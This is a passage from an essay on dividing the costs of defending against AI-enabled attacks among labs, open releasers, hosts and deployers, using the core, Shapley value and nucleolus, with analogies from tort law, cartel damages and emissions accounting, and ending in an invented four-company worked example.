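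A cost-sharing formula can give members an incentive to raise the total cost, even when they cannot leave the group. Lemaire describes a large Belgian insurer that used 11 different formulas to divide its running costs among its life, fire and accident divisions. No division could leave the company, but one manager noticed that the formula made the company's own printing department expensive to use and had some policies printed outside. This lowered the division's costs but raised the company's, because the company still had to pay for its printing department.

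AI companies could react in the same way. In the earlier example, the lab and the host would each cause defence costs of 40 alone and cause 100 together. Suppose a regulator charges the lab 70 a year and the host 30. If the lab's model earns 65 a year, the lab will withdraw it, although this reduces the defence bill by only 60. The host must then pay 40 instead of 30. Charging the lab 60 would have kept the model on the market and left the host paying 40, the same as it would pay alone. The upper limit in the reversed core is therefore useful even when payment is compulsory, provided that companies can change what they sell.

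The other answer is that the core is a standard of fairness, which applies even when no group could act on a breach. Young and colleagues argue that every group should cover at least the cost it adds, even if cooperation is mandatory, because otherwise other people subsidise it. This concern arose naturally with the Tennessee Valley dams. Flood control could not leave a dam project and build its own dam, yet the engineers still compared each purpose's charge with the cost of serving it separately. In the lab and host example, the host's charge of 30 is unfair because the host alone would have made 40 of defence spending necessary.

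This argument is persuasive for costs that a group would have caused by itself, but a legislature might still override it. If a small deployer alone would have caused a cost of 16 and the law caps its share at 10, the resulting division is outside the core, but most people would accept the subsidy as a way to protect small firms.

The argument is much weaker when parties can replace each other. Suppose an attack costs 100 and needs one lab and either of two hosts. Removing one host saves nothing, so under the reversed test neither host may pay anything, and the only division in the core charges the lab the full 100. This has some merit for incentives, since a charge might drive out a useful host without reducing the bill. But it is unfair that each host avoids paying just because the attack could have used the other. The Shapley value charges the lab about 67 and each host about 17. It fails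 the test but seems the better division.

Treating the two hosts as a single party removes the problem, but then every split between the lab and the hosts is in the core. A regulator could sensibly use the core to check the shares of groups that would have caused substantial costs on their own. Requiring every group to pass that check would bring back the main defect of but-for shares, because a company could avoid paying by showing that someone else would have done the same thing.

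## Adjusting shares for position in the chain and for fault

Under the core and the ordinary Shapley value, a careful company and a reckless one pay the same if they add the same costs. But judges dividing damages for an injury have to consider both how much of the harm each defendant caused and how badly each behaved. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) showed how to account for both in one calculation.

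They start from potential damage, the harm a group of wrongdoers would have caused without the others. This is the cost function c(S) applied to an injury. A judgment is acceptable if every group pays at least its potential damage and at most the damage it added. These are the two limits of the reversed core.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, then studied injuries that happen in stages. One party causes harm, a second makes it worse, and a third may make it worse again. They call this a sequential liability game. Let d_1 be the harm the first party causes, d_2 the harm the second adds, and so on. A later party can add its harm only if all the earlier ones have acted, so with three parties

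c(1) = c(1, 3) = d_1, c(1, 2) = d_1 + d_2, c(1, 2, 3) = d_1 + d_2 + d_3,

and any group without party 1 causes nothing. Each addition is therefore a joint part that needs everyone up to that point in the chain. Splitting the joint parts equally, as the Shapley value does, gives

x_1 = d_1 + d_2/2 + d_3/3, x_2 = d_2/2 + d_3/3, x_3 = d_3/3.

Suppose an open releaser publishes a model that by itself requires 40 in defence spending. A host then strips out the model's safeguards and sells cheap access to the result, which adds 60. The releaser pays its own 40 and half of the 60, or 70 in total. The host pays the other 30.

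The weighted Shapley value splits the 60 according to fault instead. If the host is three times as much to blame as the releaser, the weights are 1 to 3 and the releaser pays a quarter of the 60.

| Fault weights, releaser to host | Releaser pays | Host pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 to 3 | 55 | 45 |
| 0 to 1 | 40 | 60 |

### How closely the law follows this rule

American judges often consult the Restatement of Torts, a summary of injury law by the American Law Institute. Its third edition recommends dividing damages in two steps. The jury first separates the harm into parts according to who caused them. If several parties caused a part that the jury cannot divide further, it then assigns each of them a percentage of responsibility for that part.

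In one of the Restatement's examples, a driver hits a guardrail, the car door opens because its latch is defective, and the passenger is thrown out. The driver alone pays for the injuries the passenger would have suffered with the door closed, and the driver and the manufacturer share the rest. Ferey and Dehez argue that this procedure is the weighted Shapley value in legal language, where separating the injuries by cause gives the cost function and dividing the shared part gives the weights.

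Their best example is an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on the forecourt of the bank that employed her. Doctors at a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and asked the trust to contribute. The court put the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the trust 75% responsible for the amputation and the bank 25%, because the bank's negligence had brought her to the doctors. The bank therefore bore £81,947 in total and the trust £84,006. The 25% and 75% shares match the 1 to 3 weights in the AI example.

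Not every court takes the second step. In *Alpha Navigation*, a crew negligently let their ship catch fire, and the dock owner negligently sent it away before the fire was out. The court made the dock owner pay for all the additional damage. The Restatement's reporters objected that without the original fire there would have been no additional damage. The court's approach would benefit an open releaser, because the host would then owe the full 60.

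The theory fits both decisions, but this is weaker evidence for it than it seems. For harm in stages, every judgment within the limits of the core corresponds to some set of weights, so even numbers picked at random within those limits would fit. In *Alpha Navigation*, the shipowner's weight is zero. *Webb* is better evidence because the court went through the two steps.

With three or more parties, the weighted Shapley value also matches the Restatement less closely, because it uses one set of weights throughout, while a jury can choose new percentages for each part of the cost. Suppose a deployer joins the chain and adds another 60. A jury splits the host's 60 between releaser and host 1 to 3, but divides the deployer's 60 equally among all three. In total, the releaser pays 75, the host 65 and the deployer 20. Only weights of 7 to 13 to 10 give those totals, and they match neither of the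 jury's assessments of fault. A defence scheme should probably follow the Restatement here, since a releaser can be careless about one later use of its model and blameless for another.

### Whether early parties pay too much

If four parties in a chain each add 25 to a bill that totals 100, their shares under the ordinary Shapley value are about 52, 27, 15 and 6. The first party pays for the first addition alone and all four share the last, which is the reverse of the airport rule. If a fifth party adds another 25, each of the other four owes 5 more.

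Ferey and Dehez justify this pattern with two conditions: a party's payment should not depend on harm done before it acted, and a party that causes no immediate harm should pay the same as the next party in the chain. When harm occurs in stages, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets both conditions and recovers the full cost.

Few people would dispute the first condition, but the second is much harder to accept. Suppose the release alone had cost nothing and the host's stripped version had cost 100. The second condition would charge them 50 each, because neither could have caused the harm without the other. But the host removed the safeguards on purpose, and the releaser may not have known that anyone would.

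An open releaser cannot control a model after publishing the weights, but it could have tested the model first or published a weaker one. Whether it could foresee the harm depends on how specifically one describes the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites an argument that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class even when no one could predict the particular failure. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, and give less weight to exactly how it came about. By that test, a company that publishes a model skilled at writing exploits can foresee that somebody will remove its safeguards and use it in an attack. The developer of a small translation model that criminals later build into a fraud tool has a better excuse.

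But *Acting with AI* also points out that foreseeability in this general sense helps to show that a developer owed some duty of care, but doesn't settle how to divide the fault, since everyone in the chain may have foreseen misuse. The exploit-writing model's releaser should therefore pay something towards the host's 60, though not necessarily half. Charging the translation model's developer even a small part of the later costs looks unfair, so its weight should be zero.

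Even with a weight of zero, a releaser still pays the 40 that its release caused on its own, however careful it was. This problem rarely arises in negligence cases, because courts dismiss a blameless defendant before dividing the damages. A defence scheme that charges every contributor would impose strict liability on each company for its own part of the cost, and its designers should admit that. The alternative is to excuse blameless releasers altogether. The host would still owe no more than 60, and the public would cover the other 40.

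Martin Hilbert's article *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests that adequate warnings could move responsibility from the developers of an open model to those who deploy and use it. That makes sense for a hospital that ignores a warning not to use a model for diagnosis, but much less sense for criminals, who may choose a model because of a warning that it will help with anything.

### Firms that act at the same time

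Many contributors to AI risk act in parallel rather than in sequence, so their shares depend on which parties make each other's effects worse. Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages*, worked through a similar problem. Under EU law, a customer overcharged by a price-fixing cartel can recover the whole loss from any one member. The other members must reimburse that firm according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused", a term the EU directive leaves national law to define.

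Napel and Welter propose the Shapley value. They define c(S) as the overcharge that would have resulted if only the firms in S had colluded while the others competed. In their example, three firms sell different products, and the products of firms 1 and 2 are close substitutes. The cartel of all three raises the price of firm 1's product by 37.49. The price would have risen by 28.20 if only firms 1 and 2 had colluded, by 1.67 if only firms 1 and 3 had, and by 0.73 if only firms 2 and 3 had.

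Firm 3 therefore adds only 9.29 when the other two are already colluding, and little otherwise. Its share, averaged over the orders of joining, is 3.5 out of 37.49, or 9.3%. The table compares the Shapley shares with those from simpler methods. The last column shows how much of the compensation each simpler method would move from one firm to another.

| Basis for the shares | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Moved, compared with Shapley |
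|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 46.0% | 44.7% | 9.3% | |
| Equal division | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 24% |
| Units sold by the cartel | 14.8% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 38% |
| Cartel revenue | 18.9% | 46.0% | 35.1% | 27% |
| Cartel profits | 16.3% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 30% |
| Revenue under competition | 29.7% | 39.1% | 31.2% | 22% |

A customer who bought ten units from firm 1 has lost about 375. Firm 3 owes about 35 of that under the Shapley value, and 176 if the firms split the loss in proportion to units sold. Splitting it in proportion to profits works no better, and Napel and Welter object to that in principle because a firm that benefits from a harm has not necessarily caused it. A firm outside a cartel that competed honestly might gain the most from the cartel's high prices.

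Even identical firms can owe different amounts. Napel and Welter imagine cement plants spaced evenly around a lake. A builder on the southern shore would have paid much less if the nearest plant had refused to collude, but a refusal by the northernmost plant would have made less difference. In their basic model with four identical firms, the firm that sold the product owes between 25% and 50% of the overcharge on it.

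When every customer claims, some of these errors cancel out, but Napel and Welter (2021) found in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* that simple shares are still unreliable. The best simple measure depended on the market. For example, unit sales did well when firms differed in market size, and profits did best when some pairs of firms competed more intensely than others.

All these figures come from invented markets with simple demand curves. They measure how far sales or profits depart from the Shapley value, which is assumed to be the correct answer, so they cannot show that the departure is unjust. Still, the example gives a reason not to divide a defence bill by revenue. Suppose attackers combine the products of two small AI companies, and a much larger lab's model makes the attacks only slightly worse. The lab is in firm 3's position, and it would pay most of the bill if charges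 were based on revenue.

Napel and Welter suggest replacing exact estimates with yes-or-no judgments. Investigators would ask whether each group of firms could have sustained a substantial overcharge. For firm 1's product, the answer is yes for every group that includes both firms 1 and 2 and no for all others, which gives shares of 50%, 50% and zero. This moves about 9% of the compensation, far less than any method in the table. Officials dividing a defence bill could likewise ask whether a given group of companies would have made substantial new spending necessary. They would have a better chance of answering that than of estimating c(S).

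### Who would set the fault weights

Fault weights can change the charges substantially. In the example with the releaser and the host, changing the weights from 1:2 to 1:5 cuts the releaser's charge from 60 to 50. In *Webb*, each ten percentage points of responsibility for the amputation was worth about £11,200. The court explained why the trust was more to blame than the bank, but as quoted by Ferey and Dehez, it did not say why it chose 75% rather than 65%.

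Courts have practice in dividing responsibility by fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between AI developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems influenced, not defence costs. The paper also describes a reason to distrust juries' percentages. In some US states, victims who are mostly to blame for their own injuries recover nothing, and research by Best and Donohue found that juries there were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50%. Those jurors may have chosen the outcome first and then a percentage that would produce it.

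The weights in a weighted Shapley value should also depend only on conduct, which is narrower than lawyers' usual criteria for fault. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a way of tracing responsibility for an AI system back to the people behind it, the Restatement assigns shares based on both the nature of each party's risky conduct and the strength of its causal connection to the harm. The cost function already accounts for causation, so a jury that gave the host more weight because its stripped model led more directly to the attacks would be counting causation twice.

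The larger obstacle for courts is that without an attack there is usually no case to decide. Lawsuits could still help define good conduct. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A ruling might establish what adequate safeguards are, but is unlikely to determine how OpenAI should split defence costs with a host.

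A regulator could set weights for a whole industry every year. Hilbert recommends grading each party in an AI supply chain on a legal scale that runs from acting on purpose, through knowledge and recklessness, to negligence. The scale ranks conduct but does not determine whether recklessness deserves twice the weight of negligence or ten times. He also points to the US Superfund system for cleaning up toxic waste, in which, as he describes it, each polluter owes its share unless it proves otherwise. A defence regulator could similarly start with equal weights and lower a company's weight when it proves that it took care. Companies know the most about their own conduct, so it is reasonable to make them produce the evidence.

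The third option is a published safety standard that fixes the weights in advance. Cartel law already has a similar rule. If a cartel member won immunity by reporting the cartel, the EU directive limits what it owes to other firms' customers, and Napel and Welter represent this by giving the firm a weight of zero for those customers' losses. A safety standard might similarly halve a lab's weight if independent testers examined its model before release, or double a host's weight if it ignored reports of criminal customers.

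Large labs might help write the standard and fill it with precautions that only they can take. An open releaser cannot monitor its users, so a standard that rewards monitoring would penalise every open release, however carefully the developer had tested it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, describes the opposite problem, in which software providers push risk management onto users who lack the practical control to do it. It adds that for some risks, such as a model producing prohibited content, safeguards in the model work more reliably than separate safeguards in every product built on it. A fair standard would judge each company on what it controls, which for an open releaser is what it tested and what it chose to publish.

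Of the three, a published standard seems the best basis for dividing a defence bill, with a regulator to apply it and courts to hear appeals. Companies would know their weights before they acted, and nobody would need to wait for an attack to set them. But the standard should rarely set a weight at zero. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party with no exposure will invest too little in reducing it.

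### When useful work attracts blame

One objection to the Shapley value is that it penalises whoever contributes most to a joint task. Measuring defence costs instead of work only partly answers this, because it does not help a lab whose model is useful for the same reason that it is dangerous. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so the better it is at finding them, the more its developer owes.

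*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* reports the objection and responds by changing the comparison. It measures the blame for an action by how much more likely the action made a bad outcome than some alternative action would have. It also judges responsibility by what a party ought to have known, and reduces the blame when the action saved costs.

Suppose a lab's flaw-finding model adds 40 to the defence bill, and a more careful release of the same model would have added 25. If labs pay only for the costs that care would have avoided, this lab pays 15. That seems fair to the lab, but it leaves the other 25 unpaid, and if every company were careful, the public would pay the whole bill. This might be acceptable for a tool that benefits nearly everyone, but it is harder to defend when the lab has already earned a good profit from the tool. An open releaser that gave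 its model away has a stronger claim to a discount, since nobody has paid it for the benefit.

The same comparison could supply the fault weights without leaving any of the bill unpaid. Investigators would estimate how much of the 60 that the releaser and the host caused together each could have prevented by taking reasonable care. If better testing by the releaser would have saved 15 and a refusal by the host to strip the safeguards would have saved 45, the weights are 1 to 3, and the releaser pays 55 and the host 45. These weights have a clear basis, which most percentages of fault lack. But investigators would have to estimate what careful companies would have done, in addition to all the other hypothetical costs.

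## What emissions accounting shows about costs with many sources

Dividing a defence bill by fault would require estimating costs that nobody has observed. Dividing responsibility for greenhouse gases is easier because researchers can measure emissions in tonnes and test climate models against past temperatures. They still disagree about who is responsible for a tonne of carbon dioxide, often for reasons unrelated to carbon itself.

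### Counting one tonne four times

Suppose a lorry emits a tonne of carbon dioxide while delivering washing machines. An oil company extracted the oil for the diesel, a manufacturer made the machines, a haulier burned the fuel and a shop will sell the load. In corporate carbon reports, the haulier counts the tonne as a direct emission, and the other three can each count it as an indirect one. The four reports can therefore add up to four tonnes, although the lorry emitted only one. According to the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Slicing the Economy to Identify Supply-Chain Impacts*, double counting becomes a massive problem when such footprints are aggregated.

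Countries' responsibilities overlap in the same way. *The Supply Chain of CO2 Emissions* estimates that 37% of global emissions come from fossil fuels traded between countries. The country that mined the coal, the one that burned it and the one that bought the resulting steel can all look responsible for the same emissions.

Overlapping counts do little harm if companies only want to know where they could cut emissions, but they lead to overcharging when companies must pay for each tonne. With a carbon tax of 60 per tonne, four companies that each owe the full amount for the same tonne pay 240 for damage of 60. But-for shares, which charge each company for the damage that would not have happened without it, have the same problem, since removing any one of the four might have prevented the tonne.

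Whether 240 is too much depends on the purpose of the tax. Caro, Corbett and colleagues (2013), in *Double counting in supply chain carbon footprinting*, found that a planner has to allocate more emissions than firms actually produce to get the best effort from them, even when the tax equals the true cost to society. In their model, a footprint consists of separate processes, and any combination of firms can influence each one. Suppose the manufacturer could avoid the tonne by spending 20 on lighter packaging. If the four companies split the tax equally, the manufacturer would save only 15, so it won't change the packaging unless the others contribute. If it owes the full 60, it will.

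Somebody also has to decide where the chain of responsibility ends. The GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* warns that one can extend chains of influence forever, so that a company could report any tonne emitted anywhere, and that accountability weakens as the list of responsible parties grows. The list of contributors to AI defence costs has no natural end either, since chip makers, electricity suppliers and the universities that trained the engineers all helped to make frontier models possible.

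A rule can limit the chain of responsibility by making responsibility fade with distance. ISA (2024), a research group at the University of Sydney, proposes that a supplier keep half of each impact and pass the other half to its customers, who do the same. If extracting some oil emits 100 tonnes, the extractor keeps 50, the next firm 25, the one after that 12.5, and so on. *Network-based allocation of responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions* (Van den Ende, Mandel and Rusinowska, 2025) uses an adjustable discount factor instead. Either approach would stop a university from owing much for a cyberattack, but the facts about the emissions or the attack don't determine that half is the right fraction.

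### Splitting each tonne among the firms behind it

In *Essays on sustainable operations management*, Gopalakrishnan worked out two ways of counting each tonne of emissions exactly once, and he and his co-authors published both in *Management Science*. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* uses the Shapley value, and *Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains* uses the nucleolus.

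A three-firm supply chain illustrates such a game. The extractor emits 30 tonnes producing some oil, the refiner emits 20 refining it and the seller emits 10 delivering it to customers. Each firm is responsible for its own emissions and for those of the firms before it, because it buys what they make. Let c(S) be the total emissions for which at least one member of S is responsible. Then c is 30 for the extractor, 50 for the refiner, 60 for the seller and 60 for all three.

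| Rule | Extractor | Refiner | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility for each | 30 | 50 | 60 | 140 |
| Own emissions only | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Nucleolus | 15 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 60 |

The Shapley value splits each tonne equally among the firms responsible for it. All three share the 30 from extraction, the refiner and the seller share the 20 from refining, and the seller bears the last 10. The cost function has the same form as for a runway, so the airport rule gives the same charges. The nucleolus charges the extractor more, at 15, because the other two firms together save whatever the extractor pays, and at 15 their saving equals the extractor's own.

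*Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Supply Chains*, by Sosic, Cui and colleagues, proves that its version of the game always has a core and that some allocations already in use lie at the core's extreme points. In the oil example, charging each firm for its own emissions is one extreme point and charging everything to the seller is another, so the core allows both of the positions that firms would argue over.

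This c(S) is based on who is responsible for which emissions, not on what would have happened if only the members of S had acted, so nobody has to imagine a refinery without oil wells. AI investigators could avoid many hypothetical cases in the same way. For each patch or response contract, they would list the companies that helped to make it necessary and divide the cost equally among them. But they would first have to agree on the list, and every company on it would pay the same share, however little it had contributed.

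In the Shapley paper, Gopalakrishnan and his co-authors consider a regulator who does not know what it would cost each supplier to cut emissions. They prove that, among all schemes that count each tonne once, the incentives created by the Shapley value minimize the largest possible gap between actual and socially ideal pollution. An example with a single tonne helps explain why an equal split might do well on this test. Suppose three firms share responsibility for the tonne, the tax is 60, and only one firm can prevent it, but nobody knows which. Under an equal split, that firm will spend up to 20 to prevent it. If the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, the firm may be one that will spend only 15. The equal split does better in the worst case, but the firm still won't take a measure that costs 21, although it would save society 60.

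The nucleolus paper grew out of a Canadian pledge in 2016 to consider upstream emissions when assessing fossil fuel projects. Regulators could reject a pipeline whose share of emissions is too large, or make its owner offset that share. Gopalakrishnan and his co-authors represent the supply chain as a branching tree and give an efficient method for calculating the nucleolus. They also show that self-interested firms would arrive at this division if regulators imposed two simple policies. They apply the method to the proposed expansion of the Trans Mountain pipeline in western Canada.

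They value the nucleolus partly for its consistency, because these supply chains often cross legal borders. In game theory, consistency usually means that fixing some parties' shares and reapplying the rule to the other parties leaves their shares unchanged. A provincial regulator could then check the shares of firms in its own province without reopening anyone else's. This would be useful for AI, where a lab, a host and a deployer may well be in three countries.

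The paper also guarantees firms a minimum incentive to adopt cleaner technology, on the assumption that penalties do not affect revenue from a firm's main business. That assumption would be doubtful for an AI lab, which might withdraw a model because of the charge.

### How the shares depend on where pollution comes from

Ni and Wang set out a simpler problem in *Sharing a polluted river* (2007). Several regions lie along a river, cleaning each stretch has a known cost, and nobody knows exactly who polluted what. Suppose the costs are 30, 20 and 10 from upstream to downstream.

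| Rule | Upstream region | Middle region | Downstream region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local responsibility | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Equal sharing with everyone upstream | 43.33 | 13.33 | 3.33 |

Under local responsibility, each region cleans its own stretch. This makes sense if pollution stays where it enters the water, as heavy sediment might. The second rule divides the cost of each stretch equally among the region that contains it and all the regions upstream. The region furthest upstream pays its own 30, half of the 20 and a third of the 10. This makes sense if pollution flows downstream and there is no evidence about which region released more of it.

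The Shapley value can produce either division, depending on how c(S) is defined. It gives 30, 20 and 10 if c(S) is the cost of cleaning the members' own stretches, and 43.33, 13.33 and 3.33 if c(S) is the cost of cleaning every stretch their waste could reach. The axioms cannot be used to choose between the two, because the disagreement is about how water carries pollution.

Better measurements could settle the disagreement or lead to a compromise. *Sharing the cost of cleaning up a polluted river* (Li, Xu and van den Brink, 2021) proposes a family of rules that includes both of Ni and Wang's. An even mix of the two, for example, would charge the three regions 36.67, 16.67 and 6.67.

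Equal sharing with everyone upstream gives the same shares as the Shapley formula for injuries that happen in stages. Local responsibility matches a chain in which earlier parties have a fault weight of zero for later harm. For AI, too, officials would have to ask what flows down the chain, because a single rule for the whole chain would assign some costs to the wrong party. A model's ability to write exploits passes from the open releaser to every host and deployer that uses the model, which supports charging the releaser for some of their defence costs. But if a deployer leaves its customers' passwords exposed, the deployer should bear the cost, because that weakness did not come from the releaser.

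### Dividing a data centre's emissions

*Fair-CO2* (Han, Kakadia and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value to divide a data centre's emissions among the computing jobs that share it. About half of the emissions of large data-centre operators come from making equipment and constructing buildings, and operators need enough equipment for the busiest moment. A job that runs at that moment adds to these emissions, while one that runs at a quiet time may add nothing to them. Accounting based on total usage doesn't reflect this difference.

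Suppose job A uses 60 servers by day, B uses 40 by day and C uses 50 at night. The data centre needs 100 servers, and making them emits 100 tonnes.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 40.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Higher rate in proportion to demand | 48.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Fair-CO2's approximation | 51.4 | 34.3 | 14.3 |
| Shapley value | 48.3 | 33.3 | 18.3 |

The Shapley value in the last row is the benchmark. It treats each job as a party and sets c(S) at the emissions of the equipment that the jobs in S would need at their busiest moment. The value is impossible to calculate exactly for a real data centre, because the number of groups that two million virtual machines can form has about 600,000 digits.

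Fair-CO2 therefore treats periods of time as the parties. In the example, day alone would need 100 servers and night alone would need 50, so their Shapley values are 75 and 25. The method then assigns each server in use by day three times the emissions of one in use at night. To cover a month, it divides the month into three-day blocks, then divides each block into shorter ones, down to five minutes. Han and colleagues ran it on 2017 Microsoft Azure records of about 2 million virtual machines in 27 seconds, using one processor core.

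To measure accuracy, they simulated 10,000 schedules of no more than 22 jobs, few enough to calculate the benchmark.

| Method | Average error | Error for the worst-treated job |
|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 80% | 279% |
| Higher rate in proportion to demand | 31% | 90% |
| Fair-CO2's approximation | 19% | 55% |

In the three-job example, the demand-based rate comes closer to the benchmark than Fair-CO2 does. Han and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly with few jobs, and that Fair-CO2 was clearly better with more than about 15. They could not check Fair-CO2's accuracy on the Azure records because the benchmark could not be computed for them, and they acknowledge that the method can overcharge long-running jobs.

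Fair-CO2 also adjusts for jobs that slow each other down on the same server. When a gravity simulation shared a server with a geometry program, the simulation took 87% longer and the geometry program 39% longer. Usage-based accounting charges the gravity simulation for its extra time, although the geometry program caused it. Fair-CO2 charges each job for the average delay it experiences and the average delay it causes others. In another 10,000 simulations, built from measurements of real programs running in pairs, Fair-CO2's average error was 1.72%, compared with 9.7% for usage-based accounting.

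An incident response team, like a data centre, has to be large enough for its busiest periods. Officials could divide the team's cost among weeks, set a higher rate for busy weeks and charge companies for the attacks that involved their models in each week. A company whose models contributed to a surge would pay more than one whose models supported the same number of attacks spread over the year. Officials would need logs that connect attacks to models, whereas a data centre already records which job used which server.

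### When the order of removal changes a country's warming

*Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (Wheatley, 2025) divides responsibility for global warming among countries. Responsibility for carbon dioxide is fairly simple to divide because the gas's warming effect is roughly proportional to total emissions. Methane is harder because each extra tonne adds less warming when the air already contains more methane. Methane was 55% more effective at trapping heat in 1850, when its concentration was about 42% of today's.

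A methane emitter's share therefore depends on when one removes its emissions from the calculation. Removing New Zealand's emissions first, while everyone else's methane is still in the air, lowers the temperature only a little, and removing them last lowers it more. Most studies remove one country at a time from the full total, which gives its but-for share. The alternative is to calculate the warming each country would have caused alone. The table gives some of Wheatley's results in thousandths of a degree Celsius, leaving out changes in land use.

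| | Alone | Shapley value | But-for share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 199.3 | 191.1 | 184.3 |
| China | 96.6 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| Brazil | 29.5 | 25.4 | 22.5 |
| International shipping and aviation | −15.8 | −12.1 | −9.3 |
| All 22 countries and groups | 756.9 | 734.0 | 717.6 |

(Wheatley's table has the first and last totals the wrong way round.) Shipping has a negative share because its sulphur pollution cools the planet, though the size of that effect is very uncertain. Sulphur probably also explains why China's figures run in the opposite direction.

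In Wheatley's main results, but-for shares leave about 3% of the warming unallocated. An earlier study closed this gap by raising every country's share by the same percentage. Wheatley objects that the missing warming comes mostly from methane. But-for shares understate the warming due to the Umbrella Group, which includes the United States, by about 3%, and the warming due to the countries and groups with the most methane by 8% to 14%. Raising every share by 3% would still leave New Zealand's too low, and it would make China's too high, since China's but-for share in the table is already slightly above its Shapley value.

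Similar AI models overlap in much the same way, so scaling up but-for shares would overcharge a lab that nobody can replace and undercharge developers whose models can replace each other.

Wheatley also tests a shortcut that averages the warming a country would cause as the only emitter with its but-for share. For two parties, this average is exactly the Shapley value. For 22, it takes 45 runs of the climate model instead of about 4 million, and the result is within 2.5% of the Shapley value for every country in the table whose net effect is warming.

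The shortcut works for a defence bill only if no party is essential. In the earlier example of an attack that costs 100 and needs one lab and either of two hosts, the lab would pay 50 and the hosts nothing, leaving half the bill unpaid. Officials could use the shortcut for developers that openly release similar models, but not for a chain in which one company's product is useless without another's.

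### Why AI has no equivalent of a tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whether it comes from Ireland or China, so emissions accountants can add up tonnes from thousands of sources. They can estimate many of these emissions from fuel sales or electricity meters. They can also debate who should be held responsible for a tonne without having to debate how much harm it does.

Defence spending can be measured in money, but the AI capabilities that prompt it have no common unit. The cost of defence doesn't track the computing power used to train a model, the amount of text it generates or the number of downloads. A translation service may generate billions of words without making any defence necessary, while an attacker may need only one short program to force thousands of organisations to install a patch.

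Faster computing does not solve this problem. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) describes a method that can divide a power system's emissions among thousands of users within five minutes. The method works because engineers can calculate how a change in one user's demand affects the power stations. Nobody has a comparable model of how one more AI system changes what hospitals spend on security.

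Climate researchers can also reject models that fit the evidence badly. Wheatley used only versions of his climate model that matched the warming observed between 2003 and 2022. Even so, his estimate for the group containing China, India and South Africa was 0.111 degrees, plus or minus 0.03. A model of AI defence costs would have only a few years of spending to match, and in those years several labs released stronger AI models at about the same time. Many ways of dividing the costs would fit such a short record equally well.

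## A worked division among a lab, an open releaser, a host and a deployer

This example divides an invented bill of 100 among four companies: a frontier lab, an open releaser, a host and a deployer. Nobody knows what defence would have cost without one of the labs, so a real bill can't be divided completely, and all the figures behind this one are invented too. Real supply chains are much bigger. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found about 9,700 organisations in public documents from the past four years. But four companies with one role each are enough to show where the rules give different results.

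### What makes up the bill

| Companies that must all act | Invented cost | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 20 | Patching flaws that attackers could find with the lab's model |
| Open releaser | 30 | Patching flaws that attackers could find by running the open model on their own machines |
| Lab and open releaser | −10 | A saving, because some patches protect against both models |
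| Lab and deployer | 10 | Responding to attacks by unskilled people who use the deployer's coding tool, which runs on the lab's model |
| Open releaser and host | 30 | Responding to extra attacks by people who rent the host's computers to run the open model |
| Open releaser, host and deployer | 20 | Screening out fraud by automated agents, which the deployer builds on the open model and runs on the host's computers |
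| Total | 100 | |

Either model alone would have made 10 of the patching necessary. The lab's 20 and the releaser's 30 both include it, so the bill has to subtract it once. (Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss a similar case, in which two campfires merge and burn down a lodge that either would have destroyed alone.)

The cost of any group on its own is the sum of the parts whose companies all belong to the group. For example, the releaser, host and deployer would have cost 30 + 30 + 20 = 80 without the lab. The last column of the next table shows how much the bill would fall without the group, which is 100 minus the cost of everyone else.

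| Group | Cost if only this group had acted | Fall in the bill without this group |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 20 | 20 |
| Releaser | 30 | 70 |
| Host | 0 | 50 |
| Deployer | 0 | 30 |
| Lab, releaser | 40 | 100 |
| Lab, host | 20 | 70 |
| Lab, deployer | 30 | 40 |
| Releaser, host | 60 | 70 |
| Releaser, deployer | 30 | 80 |
| Host, deployer | 0 | 60 |
| Lab, releaser, host | 70 | 100 |
| Lab, releaser, deployer | 50 | 100 |
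| Lab, host, deployer | 30 | 70 |
| Releaser, host, deployer | 80 | 80 |
| All four | 100 | 100 |

The but-for shares are the first four figures in the last column: 20, 70, 50 and 30. They add up to 170 because each part appears in the share of every company it needs. The 20 for automated fraud, for example, appears in three shares. Scaling the four shares down to a total of 100 would charge the lab only 11.8, although the lab would have caused 20 by itself.

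### The Shapley shares

The Shapley value splits each part equally among the companies it needs.

| Part | Lab | Releaser | Host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, 20 | 20 | | | |
| Releaser, 30 | | 30 | | |
| Lab and releaser, −10 | −5 | −5 | | |
| Lab and deployer, 10 | 5 | | | 5 |
| Releaser and host, 30 | | 15 | 15 | |
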